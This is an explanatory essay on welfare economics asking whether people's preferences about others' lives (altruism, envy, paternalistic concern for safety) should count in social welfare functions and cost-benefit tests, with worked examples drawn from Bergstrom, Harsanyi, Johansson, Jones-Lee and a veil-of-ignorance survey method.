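# Whether Preferences About Other People's Lives Should Count in Measures of Social Welfare

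## The question and the terms it needs

Welfare economics ranks policies by how well they serve the people they affect. Like utilitarian moral philosophy, it first finds out how each person fares under each policy, then combines the results into one verdict. The first step is difficult because people have preferences about one another's lives. A parent wants a child to do well, a taxpayer wants strangers in another state to have clean water, and a bigot wants the neighbours gone. Economists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether such preferences should count alongside what people want for themselves and, if so, how much.

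Counting preferences about other people's lives can change who gets a benefit. For example, a town might have one free place on a music course and two applicants. Carla would gain 10 units of benefit and Dev would gain 8, on a scale that allows comparison between people. Dev's sister, Elena, cares about his life half as much as her own. If the town counts only the benefit to whoever takes the place, Carla gets it by 10 to 8. If the town also counts Elena's concern, that adds 4 to Dev's 8, and he gets the place by 12 to 10.

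### Private utility, overall utility and effective weight

A self-regarding preference is about a person's own life, consumption or experience, such as Elena's wish to have a good job. An other-regarding preference is about how other people (or animals) fare, such as her wish that Dev should do well. Other-regarding preferences can be hostile as well as kind. The line between the two kinds of preference is not perfectly sharp. If Elena is happier on the days when Dev plays well, her happiness is her own experience, but it is caused by something in his life.

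Economists represent a person's preferences with utility numbers, which are higher for outcomes the person ranks higher. Here v_i is person i's private utility, which depends only on that person's own situation, and U_i is the same person's overall utility, which also includes concern for others. A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's utilities into one ranking of outcomes for society. The idea goes back to the economist Abram Bergson. John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* describes Bergson's version as a function whose form each user chooses according to personal ethical or political judgements. The simplest social welfare function adds up everyone's utilities.

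A simple formula connects the two utilities:

U_i = v_i + Σ a_ij v_j, summing over every person j other than i.

The number a_ij measures how much i cares about j. If it is zero, j's fate makes no difference to i. A positive a_ij represents goodwill. At 0.5, i would give up one unit of private utility to raise j's by any amount over two units. A negative a_ij represents ill will or envy. At −0.5, i would give up one unit to lower j's by any amount over two units.

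With only two people, the formula gives U_1 = v_1 + a_12 v_2 and U_2 = v_2 + a_21 v_1. Adding them up gives

U_1 + U_2 = (1 + a_21) v_1 + (1 + a_12) v_2.

The number in front of v_1 is person 1's effective weight, the total weight that person's private utility receives once everyone's concern has gone in. If person 2 does not care about person 1, that weight is 1. If a_21 is 0.5, it is 1.5. If a_21 is −1, it is zero, and below −1 it turns negative, so that the social total rises when person 1 suffers. For any number of people the rule is the same:

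effective weight of person j = 1 + Σ a_ij, summing over every person i other than j.

The order of the subscripts matters because person j's weight depends on how much others care about j, not on how much j cares about others. Elena's love for her brother Dev raises his weight but not hers. Carla, whom nobody in the story cares about, keeps a weight of 1.

The formula is a linear version of the one that Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, uses for what he calls pure altruism. Bergstrom lets U_i be any function that rises with v_i and never falls when someone else's v_j rises, which rules out malice. The linear version is less general in form but allows malice, because a_ij can be negative. In both versions, person i cares about v_j, which is j's situation as j judges it. The formula therefore cannot express a preference that Dev wear a cycle helmet whatever Dev thinks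 about helmets.

Elena might care about Dev's overall utility, including his concern for her, and not just his private utility. Their utilities would then depend on each other. If U_1 = v_1 + b U_2 and U_2 = v_2 + c U_1, substitution gives U_1 = (v_1 + b v_2) / (1 − bc), and likewise for U_2 with the same divisor. As long as bc is below 1, this has the same form as before. Bergstrom reports a similar reduction for larger groups under reasonable conditions.

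Measuring a_ij is harder than defining it. When Elena shops, her purchases affect only her own consumption. The term for Dev is the same whatever she chooses, so she buys exactly what she would if she were selfish. *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* shows that this holds in competitive markets generally when preferences satisfy a separability condition, which makes each person's demand independent of what others have. People then behave as if they cared only about their own consumption, so market data cannot identify their other-regarding preferences. To learn a_ij, an analyst has to ask people or look at behavior outside the market, such as gifts.

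### Measuring in money

Government analysts seldom have utilities to add up, so they use money instead. A person's willingness to pay for a change is the most that person would give up to get it. In Bergstrom's notation, if x_i is the person's private consumption and the change takes the supply of public goods from y to y′, willingness to pay is the amount w_i that solves U_i(x_i − w_i, y′) = U_i(x_i, y). Replacing U_i with v_i gives the person's private value, which leaves out concern for others. Cost-benefit analysis adds these amounts across everyone affected and compares the total with the cost.

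Suppose a street lamp would cost three households $90, and the households, each thinking only of itself, would pay up to $50, $30 and $20. The total is $100, which exceeds the cost, so the lamp passes a cost-benefit test. The households could split the bill as $46, $27 and $17, which would leave each of them better off. Economists call such a project a potential Pareto improvement, meaning that its costs could be divided so that someone gains and nobody loses. Bergstrom proves that, for selfish people, a project is a potential Pareto improvement if and only if the sum of their willingnesses to pay exceeds its cost. If the sum exceeds the cost, everyone can be charged a little less than the most they would pay. Conversely, if the cost can be divided so that someone gains and nobody loses, then nobody's share is more than the most they would pay and at least one person's share is less, so the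 sum must exceed the cost.

A potential improvement can still leave someone worse off. If the households split the $90 equally, the third pays $30 for something worth $20 to it. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed the compensation principle, which counts a reform as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Hicks was uneasy about reforms in which the winners never paid the losers. Bergstrom advises treating the test as a first step and then asking who would actually pay. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, at least among selfish people. If the lamp cost $120, any division of the bill would leave at least one household worse off.

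### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities, instead of, say, looking only at the worst-off person, is the aggregation theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with three conditions about lotteries, which are choices with uncertain outcomes. First, each individual ranks lotteries by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. Second, society's ranking has the same form. Third, society respects unanimity, meaning that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for society, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for society. Given these conditions, society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

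Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the sum comes from. Ann likes apples best, Bob likes strawberries best, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get their favourite or both get a coconut. In another, it decides which of them gets their favourite and which gets a coconut. Each has an even chance of their favourite in both lotteries, so both people are indifferent between the lotteries, and society must be indifferent too. Because every outcome has a probability of one half, the social value of pleasing both must equal the sum of the values of pleasing each alone, if the outcome where both get a coconut is valued at zero.

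Some philosophers and economists reject the unanimity condition for lotteries because they think equality matters in itself. Amartya Sen argued that utilities derived from choices under risk need not measure well-being, so a weighted sum of them need not be utilitarian. Weymark (2013), who later formalised this objection, records it in the encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*. Greaves replies that Harsanyi could not have got the quantitative meaning of "well-being" wrong, because the term had no precise quantitative meaning.

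For other-regarding preferences, the gap is that the theorem does not settle whether v_i or U_i goes into the sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress that it assumes nothing about the nature of individual well-being, and *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem without selfish preferences* (1986) proves it without assuming that individuals are selfish. Harsanyi read the individual rankings as preferences, which might seem to favour U_i, since a preference about one's brother is still a preference. Greaves reads them as rankings of what is better for each person, so the choice depends on whether Dev's success is good for Elena or only something she wants.

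The two readings can disagree even about whether a plan makes everyone better off. Suppose Carla and Elena each care about Dev at 0.6, he cares about neither, and a plan would take one unit of private utility from each woman and give Dev 1.8. Each woman's overall utility would change by −1 + 0.6 × 1.8, or +0.08, so all three prefer the plan. But the private utilities add up to −0.2, so a society that sums them with equal weights must reject it. Envy can produce the opposite disagreement. If Carla has a_ij of −0.5 towards Dev, a plan that gives her 1 unit and him 3 raises both private utilities but lowers her overall utility by half a unit.

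When concern takes the linear form, each U_i is a weighted sum of private utilities, so the dispute is over how much weight each person's private utility should get. If society puts weight w_i on each U_i, person j's private utility ends up with weight w_j + Σ w_i a_ij. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) reaches a related result in a setting where each person has a separate set of individual outcomes. It addresses paternalism, the case where other people's wishes dictate what someone does in matters that affect nobody else. Under its condition on social preferences, called individual sovereignty, other-regarding preferences can influence only the weight society places on each individual.

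The theorem does not supply those weights, and the utility scales behind them are partly a matter of convention. The formula for U_i sets the coefficient on a person's own life at 1. If we divide Elena's whole utility by 1.5 so that her weights sum to 1, she places two-thirds on herself and one-third on Dev. Her preferences stay the same, but Dev's effective weight drops from 1.5 to about 1.33. If Carla's benefit is 10, Dev still gets the course place. If it is 11, he wins on the original scale, by 12 to 11, but loses on the new one, by about 10.7 to 11.

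The same gap appears when an AI does the aggregating. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* is a forum post about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal for an AI that would act on what humanity would want on reflection. The post applies the theorem to an AI that has to merge everyone's preferences into one utility function. The AI's designers would still have to choose between v_i and U_i.

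### Three policies and two complaints

One policy is to count all preferences by adding up the U_i. Bergstrom reports that the economist Michael Hanemann defends this policy for surveys of willingness to pay, arguing that a valuation with an altruistic motive is as legitimate as any other. A rival policy counts only self-regarding preferences and adds up the v_i. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, lists the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng among its supporters. Dworkin would ignore what he called external preferences, those about which goods and opportunities other people should have. A third policy, called preference laundering, counts some other-regarding preferences and removes others before adding up. Harsanyi at one stage counted altruistic preferences and excluded malicious ones, and the legal scholar C. Edwin Baker would exclude only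 those external preferences that deny people's equal worth.

People on all sides accuse each other of double counting, a phrase that covers two complaints. One is that an analyst has counted concern for other people's benefits but ignored concern for their costs. Suppose the street lamp costs $105, which is more than the $100 it is worth to the three households privately. The first household cares about the third at a rate of 0.5 and says it would pay $10 for the third to have the light. An analyst who adds that $10 gets $110 and approves the lamp. But the first household also cares, at the same rate, about the third's bill, which the analyst did not ask about. However the $105 is divided, at least one household ends up worse off than before, even when the first household's concern for the third is included. Hardly anyone defends this mistake once it is pointed out, and Bergstrom's theorems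 about benevolent societies show how to avoid it.

The other complaint is that some people get more weight because others love them, or less because others hate them. Dev's 1.5 against Carla's 1 is an example, and the analyst left out no cost there, since the place on the course was free. Ng calls this "double or rather multiple counting". Whether it is a mistake is disputed. Dworkin thought it violated the equal treatment that makes utilitarianism attractive. Baker answered that ignoring an external preference looks more like "half counting", because Elena's wish for her brother is as much hers as Carla's wish to learn the piano is Carla's.

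## A shared apartment: concern that respects the other person's own preferences

Bergstrom opens his paper on benevolent societies with Alice and Bob, who share a home and are fond of each other but keep separate budgets. For an extra $250 a month in rent, they could move to a larger apartment with a study for Alice and a lounge for Bob. Each would pay $100 a month for their own room and $50 a month for the other to have theirs, though neither would ever use the other's room. The move looks worthwhile if the $50 amounts count, because the benefits then total $300 a month, but not if they are left out, because the total is then only $200.

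### Sympathy for the other person's rent

Suppose they move and split the extra rent equally. Alice pays $125 for a study worth $100 to her, so she is $25 worse off before counting her affection for Bob. Her affection makes the loss larger, because Bob has lost $25 too. She cares about his private utility half as much as her own, so his loss adds $12.50 to hers, for a total of $37.50. Bob's total loss is the same.

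The example fits the linear formula for overall utility, with private utility measured in dollars and a weight of 0.5 in each direction. If the extra rent is p and they split it equally, each person's overall gain is

(100 − p/2) + ½(100 − p/2) = 150 − 3p/4.

This is positive when p is below $200 and negative when p is above it. (The appendix to the 2004 working paper prints the last term as 3p/2 and the limit as $100. That is an arithmetic slip, and the main text has the correct $200.)

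An unequal split doesn't help. However Alice and Bob divide the rent p, their overall gains add up to 300 − 1.5p. At a rent of $250 the total is −$75, so at least one of them loses under every division.

By the same calculation, mutual concern raises the benefits by half, from $200 to $300, and the cost by half, from $250 to $375. An analyst who includes concern on both sides therefore rejects the move, as does one who leaves it out of both. Comparing $300 with $250 repeats the street lamp mistake, because it counts sympathy for the other person's new room but omits sympathy for their rent.

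### The private-value test

A project passes Bergstrom's private-value test if the sum of everyone's private values for it exceeds its cost. Alice and Bob's move passes at any rent below $200.

When everyone's altruism is pure, a project that passes is always a potential Pareto improvement. As with selfish households, the planner can charge each person a little less than their private value and still cover the cost. Everyone's private utility then rises, and because they are pure altruists, so does their overall utility. At a rent of $180, for instance, an equal split gives each person a private gain of $10 and an overall gain of $15.

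The argument depends on what kind of concern people have. If Alice envied Bob, his gain could cancel hers. If she cared only about his safety, a change he liked might still displease her. In the 2006 *American Economic Review* version of the paper, Bergstrom therefore claims only that private valuations are appropriate if concern for other people respects their private preferences.

### When the test is too strict

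The private-value test can reject projects that everyone would welcome. Suppose Bob weights Alice's private utility at 1.5 instead of 0.5, so a $1 benefit to her is worth $1.50 to him. A project would be worth $100 to Alice and cost Bob $120. It fails the test because its private value is less than its cost. But Bob gains 1.5 × 100 − 120, or $30, once his concern for Alice is counted. Alice still weights Bob's private utility at 0.5, so she gains 100 − 0.5 × 120, or $40.

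Both would do better if Bob just gave Alice the $120. He would gain −120 + 1.5 × 120, or $60, and she would gain 120 − 0.5 × 120, also $60. They favor the project only because it moves resources from Bob to Alice, and it wastes $20 in doing so. Bergstrom points out that from a starting point like this one, even entirely wasteful public spending can count as a potential Pareto improvement if it is small enough. For example, if the government burned $5 of Bob's money and gave another $100 of it to Alice, both would prefer that to no action.

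To exclude such cases, Bergstrom asks what happens when the starting point is distributionally efficient, meaning that redistributing private goods alone could not make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Alice and Bob, who each give the other a weight of 0.5, meet this condition because a gift of one dollar costs the giver a dollar and brings back only 50 cents' worth of satisfaction.

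Between two people, ordinary generosity should solve the problem. If money matters less to people the more of it they have, Bob will keep giving until another dollar is worth no more to him in Alice's hands than in his own. With several benefactors, generosity can fall short. In the earlier example, Carla and Elena each care about Dev at 0.6. Neither would give him a unit of private utility on her own, since she would lose 1 and get back 0.6, but if both gave, each would lose 1 and get back 1.2. *A Scandinavian Consensus Solution for Efficient Income Distribution Among Nonmalevolent Consumers* (Bergstrom 1970) describes how, when two people are benevolent to a third, the third person's income is like a public good to them. The paper proves that an efficient redistribution exists through a Lindahl equilibrium, in which each benefactor pays a personal share of the total, set so that everyone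 wants the same total. A real society may not find those shares, so distributional efficiency is a strong assumption.

Even that assumption does not make the private-value test exact. Bergstrom shows this with a diagram, and a small example has the same structure. Suppose Alice uses a wheelchair and lives upstairs in a building without a lift. She has $10 and, because she can rarely get out, each dollar brings her one unit of private utility. With a lift, each dollar would bring her three. The lift costs $20 and is of no use to Bob, who is well off and gets one unit from each dollar. Each of them gives the other's private utility half the weight of their own. Before the lift, no gift in either direction would please both of them, so the starting point is distributionally efficient. Alice's private value for the lift is about $6.67, since 3 × (10 − 6.67) is about 10, so the lift falls far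 short of passing the test. But if Bob pays for the lift and also gives Alice $30, her private utility rises from 10 to 120 while his falls by 50. His overall gain is −50 + 0.5 × 110, or 5, and hers is 110 − 0.5 × 50, or 85. The lift triples the private utility Alice gets from each dollar Bob gives her, but her private value leaves this out because it is calculated as if she had only her own $10.

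Bergstrom concludes that no test based only on private values can identify every potential Pareto improvement and nothing else.

### Which direction to move

His Theorem 3 addresses the narrower question of whether a society should have more or less of a public good than it has now. It uses a marginal version of the test, based on Paul Samuelson's 1954 condition for the efficient supply of public goods.

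A resident's private marginal value for a park is the amount of money they would give up for one more acre, considering only their own use. The park passes the private-values Samuelson test if these amounts add up to more than the cost of another acre, and fails if they add up to less. According to the theorem, if the starting point is distributionally efficient, enlarging the park can be a potential Pareto improvement only if the amounts add up to at least that cost, and shrinking it can be one only if they add up to no more than that cost.

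The theorem also assumes that everyone is a pure altruist whose preferences are smooth and favour mixtures over extremes. Private utility must be concave, which rules out increasing returns to consumption. The cost function must be convex, so that each further acre costs at least as much as the one before.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the park has ten acres, an acre costs $100, and the residents' private values for the last acre total $90. The town could give up that acre and use the $100 to pay each resident slightly more than the acre was worth to them, which would raise everyone's private utility and everyone's overall utility. Now suppose a twelve-acre park, with some division of its cost, would also be a Pareto improvement on the present park. Under a combined plan, each resident would get two-thirds of their consumption under the nine-acre plan plus one-third of their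 consumption under the twelve-acre plan. The park would then have ⅔ × 9 + ⅓ × 12 = 10 acres, its present size. The town could afford this plan because costs are convex, and the plan would be a Pareto improvement on the present because people prefer mixtures. The town could therefore have made a Pareto improvement just by redistributing money, which contradicts the assumption that the starting point was distributionally efficient. So no larger park can be a potential Pareto improvement.

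A test built on private values can do this even though some improvements lower a person's private utility, as the lift lowers Bob's. The proof does not assume that every improvement raises private utilities. It relies only on the fact that, from an efficient start, there cannot be both an improvement that enlarges the park and one that shrinks it. The theorem does not cover the lift because a lift cannot be built in part, so a plan with more lift cannot be mixed with a plan with less.

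The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. If the starting allocation is not distributionally efficient, a park that fails the test may still be worth enlarging as an indirect transfer to its users. Bergstrom puts the burden of proof on those who defend projects that fail such marginal tests. They would have to argue that the project redistributes usefully and that a transfer of private goods could not do the same more efficiently.

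### Where the result came from

The theorem refines an older claim. In the 1970s, economists were studying benevolence that respects the recipient's own preferences, and in 1976 Archibald and Donaldson examined what such non-paternalism implies for the basic theorems of welfare economics. An arrangement that is efficient by people's overall utilities must also be efficient by their private utilities, because any change that raised someone's private utility without lowering anyone else's would also be an improvement by the overall ones. The efficient provision of public goods must therefore satisfy the same marginal conditions as it would if everyone were selfish.

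Bergstrom drew the practical conclusion in *When is a Man's Life Worth More Than His Human Capital?*, a 1982 book chapter on how to value risks to life. People may regard their own lives as priceless and still accept small risks for a finite sum. Since a typical safety project slightly lowers the risk of death for many people, an analyst can value it by the rate at which people trade survival probability for wealth. Bergstrom claimed that when altruism is pure, the analyst should add up private valuations and leave out the altruistic ones. Michael Jones-Lee, an economist who studies the value of safety, called the result "rather arresting" and found that it fails when people's concern for others is limited to their safety.

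The 1982 argument shows whether small changes could improve on the status quo. Benefit-cost analysts, however, have to judge particular projects, which may be large, starting from a status quo that may be inefficient. Bergstrom wrote the later paper to cover those situations, so it separates the private-value test for whole projects from the marginal test for directions of change.

### Asking people what they would pay

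Private values can be hard to collect, because people who care about others may not report them when asked. Bergstrom imagines that Alice and Bob hire a naive analyst, who asks each how much they would pay to have the larger apartment. Each says $150. The analyst reports benefits of $300 and recommends the move at any rent up to that amount, but both will be worse off if they split a rent above $200.

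A better question specifies who pays. If the analyst asks Alice and Bob the most they would each pay if they split the cost equally, each takes the other's rent into account and answers $100. Equal shares are an obvious proposal for Alice and Bob, but in a less symmetrical group the analyst might have to try many divisions. Bergstrom therefore prefers to ask each person what they would pay "for the benefits that you yourself realize", ignoring any benefits to the other person. Both again answer $100. For a public good whose quantity can vary, the analyst asks how much each person would pay per unit for a small increase, ignoring benefits and costs to others.

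The economist Per-Olov Johansson had already offered a different solution. *Altruism in cost-benefit analysis* (Johansson 1992) examined the argument that including altruism is a kind of double counting, and derived separate cost-benefit rules for different kinds of altruism. *Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life* (Johansson 1994) then proposed a survey question that asks respondents for the total they would pay, for whatever reason, if everybody else paid just enough to stay at their initial level of utility. In the apartment case, the analyst would tell Alice that Bob will pay $100, exactly what the lounge is worth to him. Bob is then no better or worse off, so her sympathy for him does not affect her offer of $100 for her study. Bob likewise offers $100 for the lounge when told that Alice will pay $100.

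Bergstrom's question requires people to set their sympathy aside, which may be hard for a parent asked about a child. Johansson's lets them keep it but requires them to imagine that each other person's tax bill exactly matches that person's benefit, which no real tax system achieves. However, Johansson's question works for more than one kind of concern. If Alice cared specifically about Bob's safety, a payment that kept his utility constant would not cancel her interest in making him safer, and her answer would reflect that interest. Jones-Lee's earlier rules for such cases follow from Johansson's question as a special case.

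Both questions assume that respondents have separate budgets, as Alice and Bob do. Bergstrom looked at couples who share one in a paper for the US Environmental Protection Agency's workshop proceedings, *Valuing Environmental Health Risk Reductions to Children* (2003). If a couple has agreed on what is fair between them, each partner answers a question about household money on behalf of both. Had Alice and Bob pooled their incomes on equal terms, each would say that the apartment was worth $200 to the household. That is the correct total, so an analyst who added the two answers would double it to $400.

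Couples who bargain are harder to analyze. A health project for one partner could increase what the two can share and still leave the other worse off, because it changes how well each would manage if they failed to agree. Bergstrom concludes that an analyst looking for potential Pareto improvements would have to use the smaller of the two partners' valuations.

### Willingness to pay behind a veil of ignorance

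Bergstrom's method removes altruism from people's answers, whereas Beeson, Chilton and colleagues, in *Citizen Preferences and BCA* (2024), want to keep it and still get correct totals. They propose a survey question that puts respondents behind a veil of ignorance, meaning that they do not know which position in society they will occupy. They borrow the veil from Harsanyi, who assumed that a person behind it has an equal chance of being anyone.

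Their model has N people in N positions, ranked by income. The person in position p receives a benefit x_p from the project and pays a share t_p of its total cost C. Other people care about that person's benefit at rate α_p and about that person's remaining money at rate β_p. The altruism is pure if the two rates are equal and paternalistic if they differ.

In the model, answers given in front of the veil can add up to the wrong total, even when respondents remember that others pay too. Suppose Alice has to pay 60 per cent of the rent and Bob 40 per cent. Taking Bob's share into account, Alice would accept a total rent of up to $187.50, of which she would pay $112.50. Bob would accept a total of up to $214.29 and pay $85.71. Their payments add up to $198.21, slightly below the true limit of $200, although only the division of the rent has changed. In a simulation by Beeson and colleagues,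 three people care about one another at a rate of 0.2, and a project brings them benefits worth £600 in all. When taxes are proportional to income, respondents report a total of £602 if the richest person gets the largest benefit, but only £558 if the poorest does.

Behind the veil, each respondent works out the highest total cost at which their expected overall utility would not fall:

C = Σ (1 + (N − 1)α_p) x_p / Σ (1 + (N − 1)β_p) t_p.

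The sums run over all positions, and each respondent's willingness to pay is C divided by N. The bracketed terms are effective weights, one on the benefits each position receives and one on the money it pays. Concern for others therefore affects the weights on both benefits and payments, and respondents give no extra weight to the position they actually occupy. For Alice and Bob, the numerator is 1.5 × 200, the denominator is 1.5, and C is $200 however they divide the rent.

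Beeson and colleagues also argue that the measure is more democratic because, behind the veil, every respondent's preferred limit on the total cost has the same weight. In front of the veil, the sum weights each person's limit by their tax share, so the views of the rich carry more weight under a proportional income tax.

When people care about everyone's private utility at the same rate, the effective weights cancel and the citizen measure equals the sum of private values, as in Bergstrom's result. The two measures differ only when concern is paternalistic or favours some positions over others.

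So far the evidence comes mostly from the laboratory. *The Value of Public Goods in Altruistic Societies*, a thesis that develops the approach, reports two experiments. In the first, pure altruism best explained people's choices in front of the veil, while behind it their choices fitted pure altruism and self-interest equally well. In the second, the tax rule affected people's valuations in front of the veil but not behind it. Both results match the theory. But if altruistic and selfish people choose alike behind the veil, as the first experiment suggests, their choices there cannot show whether the measure captures altruism. *Preferences Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, a note from Harvard's Center for Health Decision Science on a seminar by Chilton, adds that she and her co-authors also tried the method in a field survey and found it feasible and less biased than the usual questions.

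The model simplifies by assuming that benefits and costs enter linearly, that a pound is worth the same to rich and poor, and that everyone has the same pattern of concern for each position. It also assumes that people can reason as if they might be anyone.

There is a more serious problem with Beeson and colleagues' claim that the measure "correctly includes" altruism and so identifies potential Pareto improvements. They count a project as a potential Pareto improvement if the sum of everyone's overall utilities does not fall. That is a weaker condition than Bergstrom's, as a variant of their own simulation shows. Suppose that, apart from themselves, the three people care only about the poorest of them, with a weight of 0.2. A project gives £300 to the poorest, £200 to the middle person and £100 to the richest, and they pay 20, 30 and 50 per cent of the cost respectively. The citizen formula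 allows a cost of up to about £667, while the private values add up to £600.

At a cost of £640, the project passes the citizen test. The poorest person gains £172, the middle person gains £8 privately and £42.40 overall, and the richest loses £220 privately and £185.60 overall. The overall changes total £28.80, so the gains exceed the loss. But if the poorest person hands over the whole £172 in compensation, the richest is still £48 short, because the poorest no longer gains anything for the richest to be glad about. Every other division of the £640 also leaves at least one of the three worse off, even with everyone's concern for the poorest included. Private losses must exceed private gains by £40 in total, while the two better-off people will each accept a private loss of at most 20p for every pound the poorest gains. A planner who gives extra weight to the poorest may still want the project.

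## A public safety programme: concern for one aspect of other people's lives

Alice and Bob's sympathy cancels out because each cares about the other's rent as much as the other's room. Concern for strangers is often narrower. Someone who wants safer roads for everybody may never think about what other drivers would have bought with the money. Economists use the term paternalistic altruism for this concern with one aspect of another person's life, such as safety, regardless of what that person would choose.

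### The Greensboro survey

Viscusi, Magat and Forrest (1987), in *Altruistic and private valuations of risk reduction*, tried to measure people's total concern for others' safety. They interviewed 785 consumers about injuries from insecticide, at a shopping mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina. *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1987) describes how the interviews worked.

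Interviewers showed each respondent a fictitious insect spray with a professionally printed label. It cost $10 a bottle, and they explained that it caused 15 inhalation poisonings and 15 skin poisonings for every 10,000 bottles. For the 113 respondents with a child under five, child poisoning replaced skin poisoning. They then asked how much more the respondent would pay for safer versions. To keep altruism out of the answers, they checked whether respondents thought buying the safer spray would protect other households, corrected those who did, and asked again.

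Respondents without young children offered an average of $1.04 extra for a version with five fewer injuries of each kind per 10,000 bottles, or $2,080 for each pair of injuries prevented. Respondents with young children offered $1.84, or $3,680 a pair.

The researchers also asked what people would pay for an advertising campaign that reduced the risk for others. For every 1,000 injury pairs prevented, the two groups offered $5.01 and $9.06 for those in the rest of the state, and $1.72 and $2.39 for those elsewhere in the United States. According to Bergstrom, respondents would on average pay about five times as much to reduce the hazard for all North Carolinians as for themselves alone, and about six times as much to reduce it for all Americans.

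A respondent without young children would therefore pay about half a cent to spare a stranger in the same state a pair of injuries, about 1/400,000 of what the respondent would pay to prevent them at home. But North Carolina had a little over two million households in the 1980s. If two million of them would each pay half a cent, they would pay about $10,000 in total to prevent injuries that the victim's own household would pay $2,080 to prevent. An analyst who added the two sums would give that household's safety an effective weight of nearly 6.

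The same arithmetic gives people different weights depending on where they live. A household in the victim's state offers about a third of a cent more than a household elsewhere. Summed over all households, the same injuries count for about $6,000 more in a state of two million households than in a state of 200,000.

The multiples depend on a private value that varies widely with the cut in risk used to calculate it. Respondents without young children valued the first cut of five injuries of each kind at $1.04, the next at only $0.34, and the last, which removed the risk entirely, at $2.41. Using the second cut instead of the first would have lowered the private value from $2,080 to $680 per pair of injuries. Viscusi and colleagues also say that they did not design the survey to estimate how much the whole population values safety.

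### The value of a statistical life

Analysts' standard measure of the worth of preventing deaths is the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $50 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $5 million, and on average one fewer person would die, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $5 million. This is the average rate at which people in the group would trade money for small reductions in risk, not the price at which anyone would sell their life.

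*The Value of Human Life* (Brady, 2008) traces the method to the economist Gary Fromm, who proposed in 1965 that if airline passengers would pay $0.68 to remove a 1.7-in-a-million risk of death, they valued their lives at $400,000. E. J. Mishan objected that a man who accepts $100,000 for a job with a one-in-five chance of death would be unlikely to accept $500,000 for certain death. The measure therefore suits only small changes in small risks, which most safety programmes offer.

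*Self-protection, altruism and the value of statistical life* (Dickie, 2018) reports that government agencies in the United States, Canada, the European Union and Britain routinely use such values. When Brady wrote, the US Environmental Protection Agency used about $6.1 million, based on five surveys and 26 studies of the extra wages that people earn in dangerous jobs. Elephant handlers at the Philadelphia Zoo, for example, earned an extra $1,000 a year. Wages reflect what workers require to accept risks to themselves, and survey respondents are usually told to consider only their own risk. The official figure therefore leaves out whatever people would pay to keep others alive.

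Mishan thought that the value of preventing a death should include the full amount people would pay for others' safety. Jones-Lee (1991), in *Altruism and the value of other people's safety*, found that, within a utilitarian framework, this is right if and only if people's altruism is exclusively safety-focused, meaning that they care about others' safety but are indifferent to everything else that affects others' well-being.

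### When concern for safety adds to the total

The condition follows from the cost limit that Beeson and colleagues derive, if each of n people cares about everyone else at the same two rates. A dollar's worth of safety for someone else is worth α dollars to each person, and a dollar in someone else's pocket is worth β. If S is the sum of the private values that people place on a programme, everyone's overall gains add up to a positive total as long as the programme costs less than S multiplied by

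k = (1 + (n − 1)α) / (1 + (n − 1)β).

When altruism is pure, α equals β, so k is 1 and the private sum is the right value. When people care about others' safety but not others' money, β is zero and k is 1 + (n − 1)α, so the right value includes everything they would pay for one another's safety. If β is between zero and α, the right value is between these two. If people care more about others' money than about others' safety, β exceeds α and the right value is below the private sum.

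Bergstrom says that Jones-Lee found an intermediate value when concern is "safety-focussed". That fits mixed concern, but when people care only about others' safety, Jones-Lee's own result is the full amount.

Two neighbours, Farid and Greta, share a driveway onto a fast road. Warning lights would cost $250. Each values their own safety from the lights at $100 and the other's at $50, whatever the other pays. If they split the cost equally, each pays $125 for something worth $150 to them and gains $25. The amounts are the same as in Alice and Bob's case, but here the cost should be compared with the full $300, because at any cost below that, some way of dividing it leaves both neighbours better off.

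Now suppose each also cares about the other's money. If Greta losing a dollar bothers Farid as much as losing 10 cents himself, and vice versa, the highest acceptable cost falls from $300 to about $273. It falls to $250 if the figure is 20 cents, and to $200, the private sum, if it is 50 cents.

Because concern in these examples is uniform, a project with a positive total is also a potential Pareto improvement. When a dollar moves from one neighbour to the other, the first loses exactly as much overall as the second gains, so they can share out the gains until nobody loses. In the last section, where everyone's concern went to the poorest person, the project that passed the citizen test was not a potential Pareto improvement.

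*Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life* (Jones-Lee, 1992) extended the analysis to more degrees and types of concern. Bergstrom reports that the private sum also remains correct under one kind of paternalism, for instance when people judge others' safety by their own standards. Suppose Farid values his safety from the lights at $140, while Greta values hers at $60. Each gives the other's money half the weight of their own, but thinks the other's safety is worth the same dollar amount as their own. Farid would pay $70 for Greta's safety, which is $40 more than if he respected her view. Greta would pay $30 for his, which is $40 less than if she respected his. The two differences cancel, and the highest acceptable total cost is $200, as it would be if both were selfish.

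The cancellation requires that both neighbours get the same reduction in risk. It can also require a strange division of the cost. If the programme costs $199, the only divisions that suit both neighbours have Farid paying more than $199 and Greta receiving some money, because she dislikes seeing him spend so much on safety.

When people's concern for others is limited to safety, a programme can also lower everyone's private utility while raising their overall utility. If the neighbours split the $250, each is $25 worse off in their own life, since neither thinks their own added safety is worth $125. Both still favour the lights because each is willing to pay for the other's safety, even though the other, for their own sake, would rather have kept the money. Jones-Lee's theorem shows how to add up paternalistic preferences but doesn't settle whether they should count.

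### Paying for one's own safety and for everyone's

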